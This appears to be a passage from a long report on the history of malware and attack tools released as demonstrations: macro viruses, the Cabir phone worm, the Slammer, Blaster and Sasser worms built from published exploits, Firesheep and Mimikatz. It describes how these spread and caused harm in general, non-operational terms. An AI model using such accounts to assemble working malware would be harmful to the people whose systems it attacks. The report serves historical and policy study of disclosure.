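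Gordon kept in touch with three of the four and continued to interview other writers. The student stopped writing viruses, and the former writer did not start again. She called this "ageing out", a term from research on juvenile crime. But teenagers kept replacing the people who left, and some older people stayed. By 1999 the average age in one well-known group was 23, and its oldest member was 33.

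### Concept, a harmless virus that spread worldwide

In the summer of 1995 an unknown author released Concept, a virus that infected Word documents instead of programs. Word documents could contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and Word ran some of them when a user opened the file. Concept copied its macros into Word's standard template, and from there they spread to other documents the user saved. It displayed a small box containing the number 1 but did no deliberate damage. The part of the code that could have held a destructive routine contained only a comment that this was enough to prove the point.

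Most scanners did not check documents, and office workers exchanged documents far more often than programs. Within about a year, Concept was one of the most common viruses in the world, and Microsoft had accidentally distributed it on a CD-ROM.

A harmful macro virus called Nuclear appeared in September 1995, weeks after researchers had identified Concept. It added a protest against French nuclear tests to some printed documents and contained a routine meant to disable the computer every 5 April. Concept had made such viruses easy to write, because every infected document carried its source code in readable macros that anyone who received the document could open and change. Gordon reports that ordinary users seem to have created several later macro viruses by experimenting.

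Macro viruses would probably have come soon anyway. Joel McNamara, an American programmer, had written one as a demonstration in December 1994 but published it only after Concept was spreading. Microsoft eventually made Word warn users before it opened a document with macros, but users could still click past the warning.

In March 1999 the Melissa macro virus overloaded mail systems around the world by sending itself to people in each victim's email address book. Many virus writers were furious with its author. Some wiped their hard drives, and service providers closed several virus sites. One writer complained to Gordon that the angriest people had wanted their own viruses to spread too, which suggests that the rule against spreading viruses had never been very strong.

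### Cabir

On 14 June 2004 VirusBuster emailed a file to Kaspersky. Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution* recounts that the company's analysts had never seen anything like it. The code was written for a processor used in mobile phones, and they needed several hours to learn enough of the processor's machine language to understand it. The file was a worm for phones running Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones. The next day the analysts confirmed in a test that it could spread from one phone to another. The worm's author had named it Caribe, but Kaspersky called it Cabir, partly after an employee named Kabirova who happened to walk into the room.

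Cabir spread over Bluetooth, a radio link that reaches about ten metres. Ferrie and Ször (2004) explain in *Cabirn Fever* that it offered itself to the first Bluetooth device it found, even if that was a printer. It exploited no vulnerability, so the owner of the receiving phone had to accept the connection, dismiss a warning that the phone could not verify the supplier, and agree to install the program. The warning didn't help much, because phones showed it for any program that did not come from Symbian. Cabir's only harmful effect was to drain the battery in two or three hours.

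The three confirmations were a weaker defence than they sound. Mikko Hypponen, then head of research at the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, reports in *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) that many victims had at first answered no. The prompt reappeared immediately, and they could not use their phones until they accepted or walked out of range.

The author was a 29A member who called himself Vallez. Kaspersky believed he lived in France, while Hypponen thought Spain more likely. Vallez had considered sending the worm in multimedia messages, which can reach a phone anywhere. He decided against it partly because he could not tell whether the receiving phone could run the worm, and partly because the messages would cost the phone's owner money. But he had also thought about how well the worm would spread, and his comments in the source code mention trains and restaurants as likely places.

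Vallez does not seem to have released Cabir himself. *Status of cell phone malware in 2007* (Hypponen, 2007) reports that Vallez put it on a website, and that within weeks somebody had downloaded it and released it in Southeast Asia. Kaspersky says that both antivirus companies and other virus writers had received Cabir, and that it was infecting phones in the Philippines a month later. On either account, Vallez kept to the scene's rule, but this did not stop the worm from spreading.

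By the summer of 2005, Kaspersky and F-Secure had reports of Cabir from more than 20 countries. One infected phone was enough to put a country on their lists, so the count does not measure how common the worm was. The best-known outbreak was at the World Athletics Championships in Helsinki that August, where the crowd brought many phones within the worm's short range and the stadium displayed warnings on its big screen.

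### How the source code got out

Virus writers expected 29A to publish Cabir's source code in the next issue of its magazine. Before it did, F-Secure found two new variants. F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2004) reported on 27 December that they seemed to come from the original source code. The first Cabir could infect only one other phone each time its host restarted, but these variants had no such limit. *Source Code for Cabir Cell Phone Worm Released* (Naraine, 2004) reported that Gostev believed someone had obtained the code early.

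Another antivirus company, Sophos, disagreed. It had found source code on the website of Marcos Velasco, a Brazilian who called himself an expert on mobile viruses. According to Network Computing's *Phone Worm Source Code Out, Expect More Threats* (2004), Sophos believed this was the code of the two new variants. Velasco said he had written it from scratch. Kaspersky later compared his code with Cabir's and found them very similar, but left open whether he had copied it. F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2005) reports that 29A released the original source code to the public on 4 January 2005, but this did not settle where Velasco's code had come from.

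Most of Cabir's direct variants came before that release. Help Net Security's *Symantec Mobile Security 4.0 For Symbian Protects Smartphones From Viruses* reports that Symantec had counted 11 new variants by the end of December 2004. Kaspersky, which may have counted differently, knew of only 15 versions in August 2006. Like the Bulgarians who shortened Vienna, the makers of some early variants worked from the finished program, but they only renamed its files and replaced some of the text. If Gostev was right, other variants came from an early leak of the source code.

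The source code mattered more for people who wanted the worm to do something new. Velasco's next worm, Lasco, could also hide inside other installation files on a phone. In November 2005 Kaspersky found Pbstealer, a program that someone, probably in China, had placed on a hacked Korean website about an online game. Pbstealer used Cabir's Bluetooth code to send the victim's address book to the first device it found. This was the clearest case of someone weaponising Cabir, since Vallez's original worm stole nothing.

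Comwar, a worm that appeared early in 2005, spread by multimedia message as well as Bluetooth. Its Russian author did not publish the source code. By August 2006 Kaspersky knew of seven versions. Apart from the author's own, most were copies with altered text. Comwar had led to only one new family of malware, compared with three from Cabir. Kaspersky concluded that the lack of published source code had held imitators back. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two worms, and Cabir was several months older. Velasco had also published Lasco's source code, yet Kaspersky had recorded no further variants of it by August 2006.

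Comwar's author kept his code to himself, but that did little to limit the worm itself. It reached about as many countries as Cabir in less time, and it did more damage. In June 2006 one large Russian phone company was finding about 5,000 infected messages a week, and those messages cost the senders money.

More than half of the versions of several destructive Symbian programs included a copy of Cabir, which their makers had adapted to carry the whole package to other phones. In one early attempt, the destructive part crashed the phone before the worm could spread.

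### What would have happened without Cabir

Phone worms would probably have arrived without 29A. In early 2004, Gostev told a journalist that he expected the first phone virus within a year. Symbian was the most popular smartphone system, and Nokia gave programmers good tools for writing Symbian software. Anyone who could make an installation file could write a program like Skuller without any knowledge of Cabir. Skuller appeared in November 2004 and disabled phones by replacing system files.

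Cabir was the first to show that a worm could spread between phones over Bluetooth, and later authors used its code to spread their own programs. F-Secure counted more than 200 malicious programs for phones within two years and more than 350 within three. Cabir may have brought this growth forward by some months, but it cannot account for most of it, because the largest family was Skuller, with 31 versions by September 2006.

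### How phone makers and antivirus companies responded

Antivirus companies reacted first. F-Secure's analysts examined infected phones in the bomb shelter under their office, with a guard at the door, because an infected phone could spread the worm to passers-by's phones as soon as it was switched on. Kaspersky set up a shielded room and later a department for mobile viruses. Both companies sold protection for phones. In January 2005, a week after 29A released the source code, the industry group responsible for Bluetooth published advice on using it safely.

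Symbian had designed the phone makers' main defence, a system called platform security, before Cabir appeared. It allowed a program to use potentially dangerous functions only if the phone had reason to trust it. For many of these functions, a developer had to pay for testing and obtain a digital signature. Craig H (2009), who had worked on security at Symbian since 2002, writes in *The Symbian Signed Story, Part 3* that the first phones with this system shipped in March 2006, 21 months after Cabir. He wished they had shipped a year earlier, in time to limit Comwar, but he found it hard to persuade customers that a threat was imminent until they had experienced it.

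That supports part of the case for demonstrations. Cabir was the first real example Symbian could point to, though it did not give the company the idea for its defence. Comwar may have been more persuasive, because it cost phone companies money and they began filtering messages to stop it. Nokia's agreement in October 2005 to install Symantec's security software on its phones is weaker evidence of Cabir's influence. *Nokia adding Symantec security to phones* (2005) says the two companies had worked on the design for two years, so they must have begun before Cabir.

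In 2009 a malicious program called Sexy Space still obtained valid signatures under the new system. Symbian revoked them promptly, but The Register (2009) reported that most phones did not check for revoked signatures unless the owner changed a setting. Sexy Space reached few users. Symbian malware declined mainly because fewer people used Symbian phones. Kaspersky's *The very first mobile malware* (2014) reported that more than 99 per cent of the company's mobile malware samples were by then for Android.

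### The end of the scene

Martin reported in *29A folds* (March 2008) that VirusBuster, who seemed to be the group's last active member, had closed it. VirusBuster had tried to reach Vallez so that they could decide together, but got no answer.

The Register gave two reasons why groups like 29A were disappearing. Criminals had begun to pay for malicious software, so skilled authors could sell the kind of code that earlier hobbyists had given away. Hypponen dates this change on PCs to about 2003. The police had also become more active. David Smith, who released Melissa, received a 20-month prison sentence in 2002, and in January 2005 an American court sentenced a teenager to 18 months for a minor variant of the Blaster worm. Gostev says police arrested members of 29A in Spain, Brazil and the Czech Republic. His company still recognised code by other members, so he concludes that they went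 on writing malicious software.

Gordon had argued in 1999 that the law did little to deter young virus writers, who cared more about the opinion of friends and family. The Register's explanation may still be compatible with this, because virus writers were older by 2008, and an adult with a career has more to lose from a conviction than a schoolboy. Her idea that virus writers age out also helps to explain the decline. People had always left the scene, but by 2008 too few newcomers were replacing them.

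The magazines did not die out completely. Phrack still appears, and in 2021 a group of Linux enthusiasts started tmp.0ut, a zine about the file format of Linux programs, including ways to infect them. In *Underground worlds*, an essay on the zine's site, s01den (2020) compares virus writing with skateboarding and graffiti, and complains that people rarely imagine anyone writing malicious software without wanting to spread it. He had become interested in hacking only a few years earlier, when he came across French zines from the 2000s.

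## Slammer, Blaster and Sasser: published exploits that became worms

Virus writers had zines, but around the year 2000, people who published exploits usually posted them to mailing lists. Bugtraq, founded in 1993, had moderators who checked messages before subscribers saw them. Full-Disclosure, founded in 2002, let almost everything through. Administrators, vendors, security companies and hackers all read these lists, so an exploit reached attackers and defenders at the same time.

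Many people who posted exploits thought, as Schneier did, that they had no choice because vendors acted only under public pressure. Martin added in USENIX's magazine in 2000 that warnings from CERT and similar organisations were often too vague for administrators to fix anything themselves. The debate was still going on in 2005. An employee of a company that published exploits had asked both lists for help in persuading a sceptical industry analyst, and Evanchik (2005) replied in *Publishing exploit code*.

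The argument that publishing exploits pressures vendors to fix flaws does not fit the best-known worms of the period very well. In each case where somebody published an exploit, Microsoft had already released a patch. Publication could still encourage people to install the patch, but it could no longer push Microsoft to release one.

| Worm | Patch | Published exploit | Worm appeared | Patch to worm |
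|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 2002 | August 2002 | 25 January 2003 | About six months |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 25 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Witty | March 2004 | None | March 2004 | About a day after the advisory |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 24 and 29 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days |
| Zotob | 9 August 2005 | 10 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 5 days |

### Slammer

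In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, David Litchfield describes finding several flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server database software in May 2002, while testing a German bank's security. He sent Microsoft an exploit, and the company agreed that he could talk about the flaws at the Black Hat security conference because the patch would be ready by then. He demonstrated his code there and warned that the flaws could lead to the next big worm.

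Slammer appeared six months after the patch. It was only 376 bytes long, so a copy fitted into a single network packet. An infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Code Red infections had doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001. Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before anyone could react.

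The same team counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). This is a lower bound, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from trying the addresses the team was watching. McAfee estimated 250,000 at the time (Knight, 2003, *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*). Slammer had no destructive routine, but its traffic overloaded networks. It disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. It also disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant, according to testimony from the US Congress's audit office (Dacey, 2003, *Information Security*).

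Litchfield himself supplied the best evidence that the worm's author had used his code. In *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*, posted to Bugtraq four days after the outbreak, Litchfield (2003) said that the worm used the same memory addresses as his exploit and had the same filler instructions in the same place. The filler, which some people had taken for a Chinese hacker's signature, came from Litchfield's code. The rest of the worm was different. His program gave an attacker remote control of the server, whereas Slammer only spread. Moore and colleagues also concluded that the author had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit.

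Litchfield thought his code had saved the worm's author about 20 minutes, since the author clearly knew how to write such exploits. He had an obvious interest in believing this, and Moore and colleagues rated the author's skill as decent but not remarkable. Twenty minutes also seems low, because without Litchfield's talk the author would first have had to find the flaw by studying the patch. But the worm came six months after the patch, so even a few days of extra work would have made little difference.

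He was nevertheless shaken. *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* (Smith, 2003) quotes him telling the newspaper, "I will probably no longer publish such code." In his message to Bugtraq, he said he was undecided. He worried that a future worm might disable emergency services and kill someone, and he did not want to have contributed. He also asked for data on why people had or had not installed the patch, which would have helped settle the question.

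A week later he had decided to keep publishing, for reasons Leyden (2003) reports in *Slammer*. He argued that thousands of people could find a flaw within minutes by comparing the patched program with the old one, so attackers would have exploits anyway, while publication helped the makers of detection tools catch up. Seven people had told him that they had used proof-of-concept code to get a bigger security budget. No one who wrote to him after his Bugtraq message had asked him to stop, but Bugtraq readers were hardly a neutral group.

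### Blaster

In June 2003 a group of Polish researchers called Last Stage of Delirium told Microsoft about a flaw in a networking component that ran by default on every recent version of Windows. Microsoft confirmed it within hours and released a patch 18 days later. The group's *Critical security vulnerability in Microsoft Operating Systems* (2003) announced the flaw on Bugtraq the same day and urged people to install the patch, but gave no code or technical details. The group had written two working exploits, according to ITWeb, but kept both private. Several researchers did the same in 2019 with their exploits for BlueKeep, another Windows flaw.

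This did not delay experts for long. In Errata Security's *10 years of Blaster* (2013), Robert Graham, then chief scientist at Internet Security Systems (ISS), recalls the day of the announcement. A colleague compared the patched software with the old version while Graham examined how the component handled requests, and each found the flaw within an hour. About three hours later, the colleague had a rough but working exploit. Graham warned customers that a worm was imminent. He expected a public exploit within a week and a worm the day after that.

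XFocus, a Chinese group, published exploit code on 25 July, nine days after Microsoft announced the flaw and released a patch. eWeek reports that, according to a US criminal complaint, the group had rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch. On 26 July HD Moore, an American researcher, posted a working exploit to the Full-Disclosure mailing list, and more followed within the week. Before the announcement, sensors on an unused block of internet addresses had recorded at most ten computers a day probing for the vulnerable component. Afterwards they recorded between 100 and 300 a day, with higher peaks each time a new exploit tool came out.

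Blaster appeared on 11 August. It contained code copied from HD Moore's exploit and used that exploit's back door to transfer the rest of itself to each new victim. Graham analyzed the worm and found other copied pieces, including one with a mistake so distinctive that he could find the original with a web search. The worm's author had failed to make it resend lost data, so it stopped spreading well once it had congested a network. Graham had expected Blaster to bring down the internet and thought only this incompetence had prevented that.

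Published code therefore probably mattered more for Blaster than for Slammer. Someone who made these mistakes may well have been unable to build an exploit from the patch, which would put Blaster's author in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. But it is hard to blame any one publisher, because several exploits came out within days of each other. If HD Moore had not published his, the author could have used another. If everyone had followed LSD's example, the worm might have come much later, or not at all.

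Someone even less skilled could then reuse the worm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005), Jeffrey Lee Parson, who had just turned 18, modified Blaster and released his version within a day or so. Government lawyers calculated that it infected more than 48,000 computers.

Estimates of the original worm's reach differ by a factor of about a hundred. The sensors counted roughly 106,000 infected addresses in a day, and Dacey cites a reported 120,000-plus in the first 36 hours. Graham guessed that the total was well over 10 million, noting that the US Defense Department alone had more than 100,000 infections. Microsoft said its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. The sensors may have missed many infections, since they detected no infection attempts from nearly 95 per cent of the networks then connected to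 the internet.

The damage is also hard to measure. Blaster forced the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration to close, and 19 research universities surveyed spent an average of about $300,000 each recovering from the worm and its variants. The security firm mi2g estimated that all malicious software cost $32.8 billion that August, but this is best treated as a guess.

The published exploits also led to more effort on defence. *Critical Windows Flaw a Potential Springboard for Damaging Worm* (Bekker, 2003), published two weeks before the outbreak, reported that after the exploits appeared Microsoft took the unusual step of putting warnings on its main home page and elsewhere on its website. Three days after XFocus released its code, the US government asked federal agencies to report whether they had installed the patch. Many said they had finished, and these agencies reported few infections.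 However, the government had been issuing warnings since 17 July, so the exploits were not the only reason for this response. Most of the public did not respond to the warnings or the exploits, and by Graham's account only a small percentage of vulnerable desktop computers had the patch when Blaster arrived.

### Sasser and Zotob

The flaw behind Sasser better illustrates what people on the lists complained about. eEye, an American security company, reported it to Microsoft in October 2003, and Microsoft took 188 days to release a patch. Help Net Security's *Information Quotes on Sasser Worm* dates the first public exploit, a limited one, to 24 April 2004. On 29 April someone using the name houseofdabus published another.

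*Will the Sasser worm become the next Blaster?* (Pullum, 2004) cites an analysis by the security company LURHQ, which found that the first version of Sasser was compiled on 30 April. Three more versions followed within two days. Sasser shared code with Netsky, an earlier email worm, and Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote both. He already knew how to write a worm that spread by email, and the exploit let him write one that spread without any action by its victims.

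The evidence that Sasser used published code is less direct than for Slammer or Blaster. Hypponen pointed out in *New worm using a fresh exploit found* (2005) that Sasser came out within two days of the houseofdabus exploit. Debby Fry Wilson of Microsoft's security response centre says in Naraine's *Sasser* (2005) that at least three proofs of concept were circulating on mailing lists and that someone turned them into the worm. She dates that step to 27 April, before houseofdabus released his code, so her account does not point to his exploit in particular.

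Other attackers had used the exploits before Sasser appeared. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Sasser Worm, Week in Review* (2004) found that recent versions of Phatbot, a program for controlling hijacked computers, seemed to contain a working exploit for the same flaw. A Bugtraq subscriber also reported that intruders were breaking into unpatched machines and using them to store pirated software. Sasser got most of the attention because it made computers restart repeatedly.

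Graham thought Sasser was more competently written than Blaster but infected fewer machines, because many people had installed firewalls in the meantime. He gives no count. Microsoft told Naraine that recovery from Sasser took five days, compared with 38 for Blaster.

On 10 August 2005, houseofdabus published another exploit, this time for a flaw in the Windows feature that recognises newly connected devices. Microsoft had patched the flaw the day before. Help Net Security's *Major Botwar Increases in Scale and Force* describes houseofdabus as a Russian individual, while eWeek describes a group. Four days after the exploit was published, antivirus companies found the Zotob worm. Hypponen first said that Zotob might be using the exploit, then told eWeek that somebody had combined the exploit with freely available code for making worms. Zotob's author therefore needed to write very little.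 By 17 August, according to Hypponen's *The global PnP problems* (2005), nine worms and similar programs were exploiting the flaw.

Zotob disrupted some large organisations, probably because employees brought infected laptops to work. One estimate put the average cleanup cost at $97,000 per affected company. But Microsoft (2005) said the worm had affected only a small number of customers and threatened only Windows 2000.

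The time between patch and worm fell from 26 days for Blaster to 17 for Sasser and five for Zotob. Maiffret (2004), in *New LSASS-based worm finally here (Sasser)*, warned against reading too much into such comparisons, because people usually date a worm from its discovery and security companies had become much quicker at finding worms. He wrote that Code Red had crashed web servers for about a week before anyone realised a worm was responsible. Quicker detection can hardly explain Zotob, though, because its author had a ready-made exploit the day after the patch.

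### Witty, a worm without a published exploit

The Witty worm shows that an author could write a worm without public exploit code. It appeared in March 2004, about a day after an advisory about a flaw in security products from ISS, Graham's company, and nobody had published an exploit. Maiffret, whose company eEye had found the flaw, called Witty the fastest-released worm ever.

Witty's author may have worked out the attack from the advisory and the patch. Graham's colleague had needed only about four hours to do this for the Blaster flaw, so a skilled person could have written Witty in a day. Alternatively, the author may have already known about the flaw and hurried to use it before people installed the patch. Only the second case would strictly be independent discovery, because in the first the author learned where to look from the announcement. Either way, withholding exploit code would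 not have prevented the worm.

Witty is only one case, though, and its author was unusually capable. If such people had often released worms, one should have appeared in the nine days between the Blaster patch and the first public exploit, but none did. Millions of computers were vulnerable during that time, and experts could build an exploit in an afternoon. Many people with the necessary skill evidently either did not want to cause an outbreak or preferred to break in quietly. Published exploits supplied the hardest part of a worm to people who wanted to release one but could not have written that part themselves. LSD therefore did gain time by withholding its code, although this would not have delayed someone like Witty's author.

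### What changed afterwards

In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began releasing most patches on one fixed day a month so administrators could plan for them. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP that turned on the built-in firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. A firewall blocks unexpected connections from outside, which Blaster and Sasser relied on. By May 2005, Wilson told Naraine, 200 million customers were installing patches automatically.

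Two years after Blaster, Microsoft found few infections by either worm on machines with Service Pack 2. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a company manager credited Microsoft's improvements to Windows. The firewall probably helped, but Service Pack 2 also contained the patches for both flaws, so these machines would have resisted the worms without the firewall. Zotob's limited spread doesn't show much about the firewall either, because Windows XP users were not at risk from that worm. Maiffret told Naraine that the year without a big worm had nothing to do with Microsoft. He said there had been only about five major worms in five years, and nobody had happened to write another.

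Evanchik gave published exploits some of the credit for these reforms. He argued that proof-of-concept code can do temporary harm and still improve security, and cited Blaster, after which people learned to use firewalls and Microsoft turned them on by default. But people learned this from the worm itself rather than from the published code. Litchfield's experience with SQL Server suggests that a demonstration could achieve little without a worm. He guessed from his security tests that nine out of ten servers still lacked the patch just before Slammer, despite his talk and his warning, and that only one in ten lacked it immediately afterwards.

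Publication deserves indirect credit for what people learned from a worm only to the extent that it caused the worm. For Slammer it deserves little, because the worm's author could probably have managed without Litchfield's code. It has a better claim for Blaster, but the owners of the infected machines were harmed. Graham went further and argued that Blaster was the best thing that could have happened to the internet, because people cleaned up their systems before more competent worms arrived. He thought Sasser would otherwise have brought the internet down. This is speculation, and he had wrongly predicted that Blaster would do the same.

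Microsoft had also begun to change before any of these worms. In January 2002, a year before Slammer, Bill Gates sent employees a memo telling them to put security first. Litchfield had heard that after Slammer the company stopped work on the next version of SQL Server while its programmers searched the existing code for flaws. He thought Microsoft would have reached the same point without the worm. Blaster, which hit ordinary desktop computers, had more to do with the firewall and the monthly patches, but Microsoft might well have introduced them eventually.

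The worms had less to do with disclosure deadlines, which push slow vendors to produce patches. Most owners of the infected machines had failed to install a patch that already existed. The 188 days that eEye waited for the patch for the flaw Sasser exploited are a better argument for deadlines than the worm is. CERT/CC had adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and by September 2003, according to Dacey, a group of security companies and vendors had issued a voluntary framework for reporting flaws. Project Zero's deadline came much later.

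In 2005 Maiffret predicted far fewer worms, though he expected the flaws that made them possible to remain. He told Naraine that a big outbreak frightens people into installing patches, and that criminals who want to break into computers prefer them unpatched.

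## Attack tools released to teach or to force a fix: Firesheep, Mimikatz, Hidden Tear and PromptLock

In October 2010 Eric Butler, a programmer who published as codebutler, released Firesheep, a tool that made it easy for anyone on an open Wi-Fi network to take over other users' accounts on many large websites. Users could not fix this weakness themselves, whereas most owners of the machines that Slammer, Blaster and Sasser infected could have installed a patch beforehand. The websites had known about the weakness for years. Butler was angry about it and hoped the publicity would force them to act.

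### Firesheep

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to identify the user. In 2010 most big sites encrypted the password at login but not the cookie afterwards. *Firesheep* (2010), codebutler's announcement of the tool, describes cookies on an open network as "basically shouted through the air". Anyone who intercepted a cookie could do almost everything its owner could do on that site.

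Firesheep was a free add-on for the Firefox browser, and Butler also published its source code. It showed the names and photographs of people nearby who were using a vulnerable site, and double-clicking on a person opened their account. Butler thought the only effective remedy was for sites to use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, on every page.

The attack was old. In codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*, Butler and Ian Gallagher, a security consultant who had presented the tool with him, listed earlier programs that did the same thing. Robert Graham's company, Errata Security, had released a pair in 2007, and others had followed in 2008 and 2009. Each got some press coverage, but very little changed. People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day, and 919,997 times by December, when Butler and Gallagher (2010) reviewed the response in *Firesheep*.

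That is close to a natural experiment, because the weakness and the attack were the same as in 2007 and the main difference was that Firesheep required no skill. It therefore helped a bored customer in a coffee shop far more than it helped a competent attacker. Fratto (2010), in *Releasing Firesheep*, needed three minutes to download it, install it and take over his wife's Facebook session. He thought Butler had the right intention but did the wrong thing. The download figures don't settle the matter, because they don't show how many people used the tool on strangers.

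Users had few good defences. A stolen cookie often kept working after the user logged out, and a news page with a Facebook button could expose the reader's Facebook cookie. Butler and Gallagher complained that journalists told people to stay off open Wi-Fi, as if the network were at fault. Antivirus companies began to target Firesheep, but the cookies were still unencrypted.

### How quickly the websites encrypted everything

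| Site | HTTPS as an option | HTTPS by default | Default relative to Firesheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2008 | January 2010 | 9 months before |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 | 16 months after |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 | 33 months after |

Google encrypted Gmail by default without pressure from Firesheep. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, explained that the company had at first left the choice to users because encryption could make mail slower, and had then spent months studying the trade-off. *Case Study #1*, a history of web encryption by the American think tank New America, attributes the change to Chinese hacking of Google. But Dark Reading's *Gmail Traffic Now Encrypted By Default, But Will Organizations Heed The Shift?* reports that Schillace denied this at the time and said the change had been planned for about six months. Google had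 discussed the idea publicly in June 2009, which supports his account.

Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months after Firesheep. Rice (2011), in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, mentioned public Wi-Fi as a reason to use it. Threatpost's *Facebook used social authentication* (2011) reported that Facebook's security team had also found evidence that Tunisia's government was stealing the passwords of users all over the country. eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* reported that the company had used HTTPS in its response. Facebook might therefore have offered the same option that winter even without Firesheep.

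The link to Twitter is more direct, though not certain. On 2 March 2011 someone took over the actor Ashton Kutcher's Twitter account while he was at the TED conference in California. The intruder posted two messages, which complained that the account lacked encryption and dedicated the stunt to young protesters around the world (Los Angeles Times, *Ashton Kutcher's Twitter account gets hacked, Punk'd, at TED Conference*, 2011). According to The Register's *Firesheep hack catches out Mr Demi Moore* (2011), the intruder had probably captured Kutcher's login over open Wi-Fi. Thirteen days later Twitter (2011) added a setting that kept users on HTTPS. Users could already reach the site over HTTPS by typing the full https:// address, so the setting may not have taken long to build. Twitter made HTTPS the default in February 2012 (Rashid, *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*, 2012).

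US senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated Firesheep in a coffee shop. Fox Business' *Sen. Schumer Calls for Increased Public WiFi Security* reports that he named the tool when he wrote to major websites asking them to use HTTPS by default. He pointed out that the flaw had been well known since at least 2007.

Offering encryption as an option was much easier than turning it on for everyone. The Facebook engineer Scott Renfro described the obstacles in *Secure browsing by default* (2013). Other companies' games and applications ran inside Facebook's pages, and browsers would not display them on an encrypted page until each had its own HTTPS connection. Facebook gave the developers 150 days to arrange this. Setting up an encrypted connection also required extra messages back and forth, which added about 40 milliseconds from Vancouver but could add 600 from Jakarta, so Facebook had to build servers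 closer to its users. Some older phones could not use HTTPS at all. About 35 per cent of users had turned the option on before Facebook began moving everyone else, and the rest stayed exposed until it changed the setting for them.

New America says that Firesheep helped publicise the problem, but gives most of the credit for the spread of HTTPS to Chinese hacking and to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which began in June 2013. That is right for the web as a whole but not for Twitter and Facebook. Twitter had switched more than a year before the leaks, and Facebook switched eight weeks after them, which was hardly enough time to rebuild its systems. Smaller sites moved later, helped by Let's Encrypt, a service that made the certificates HTTPS requires much cheaper and easier to get. According to EFF, an American digital rights group that helped run the project, Firefox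 users loaded 27 per cent of pages over HTTPS in 2013 and 78 per cent about ten years later.

Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *The Cracked Cookie Jar*, called Firesheep a catalyst, but in 2016 they could still steal useful cookies from many of the 25 services they audited. Google, Yahoo and Amazon encrypted only some of their pages. A stolen Google cookie could reveal someone's home and work addresses, and a Yahoo cookie let the thief send email from the victim's account. The researchers monitored about 15 per cent of the traffic on Columbia University's public wireless network for 30 days, without opening anyone's account, and counted 282,459 accounts that exposed such cookies. Some people were probably counted more than once, but the problem was plainly still common.

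Firesheep probably led Facebook and Twitter to offer HTTPS as an optional setting some months earlier than they otherwise would have. It may also have led them to make HTTPS the default sooner, though engineering and cost seem to have determined most of that timetable.

### Mimikatz

In 2011 Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, found that Windows kept the encrypted passwords of logged-in users in memory, along with the key to decrypt them. The feature responsible, WDigest, helped large organisations authenticate their users. CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* reports that Delpy told Microsoft about the weakness and the company dismissed him. According to Compass Security, a Swiss security firm, he said in a 2012 talk that Microsoft considered all his findings normal.

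Microsoft's view had some logic. Only someone with administrator rights can read that part of memory, and a person with those rights already controls the computer. But the same password often works on several of a company's computers. If a technician has recently logged in to repair an infected laptop, an intruder who reads the technician's password from memory may be able to log in to every other computer on the network.

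Delpy published a program, Mimikatz, that read the passwords out. In a set of French slides, *mimikatz* (Delpy, 2015), he described it as a project for learning the programming language C and added that he did not especially like discovering some of its uses. He released the source code later. According to SecurityWeek, a man in a dark suit demanded a copy of Mimikatz on a USB drive after Delpy finished a conference talk. Delpy gave it to him and at once released the code to everyone, because he thought defenders should understand a program that criminals were likely to use against them. By then, secrecy could not have kept the tool from this man or whoever had sent him, but it could still have kept it from many other attackers.

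Defenders first responded by switching off the components that kept passwords. SANS Institute's *Protecting privileged domain accounts* soon had to update its advice, because Delpy had discovered that another part of Windows also stored passwords and had extended Mimikatz to read them. In 2013 Microsoft let organisations disable WDigest, starting with Windows 8.1. According to CIO, Microsoft first disabled WDigest by default in Windows 10, while Praetorian's *Mitigating Mimikatz WDigest cleartext credential theft* counts Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012 as safe by default. Either way, Windows 7 machines remained exposed unless somebody changed the setting, and on newer versions an intruder with full control of the machine could turn the feature back on.

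Microsoft did nothing after Delpy reported the problem privately but changed Windows after he published Mimikatz, so publication probably prompted the change. The change took at least two years, and people mostly got the new default by buying or installing a newer version of Windows.

SecurityWeek calls Mimikatz a staple of cybercrime and links it to the alleged Russian hacking of the German parliament in 2015 and 2017. The Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz* describes its use by intruders against US state and local governments. By then, besides reading stored passwords, the tool could forge login credentials for every computer on a network if the attacker had already taken over the network's central server.

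The best-known case is NotPetya, a worm that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but its makers had discarded the key. Comae Technologies' *The Triple A Threat* (2017) concluded that it was probably a state's attack on Ukraine, released on the eve of a national holiday. The paper called it "Frankensteinware" because its makers had assembled it from existing parts. They had altered someone else's ransomware and added Mimikatz, ordinary Windows administration tools and EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency.

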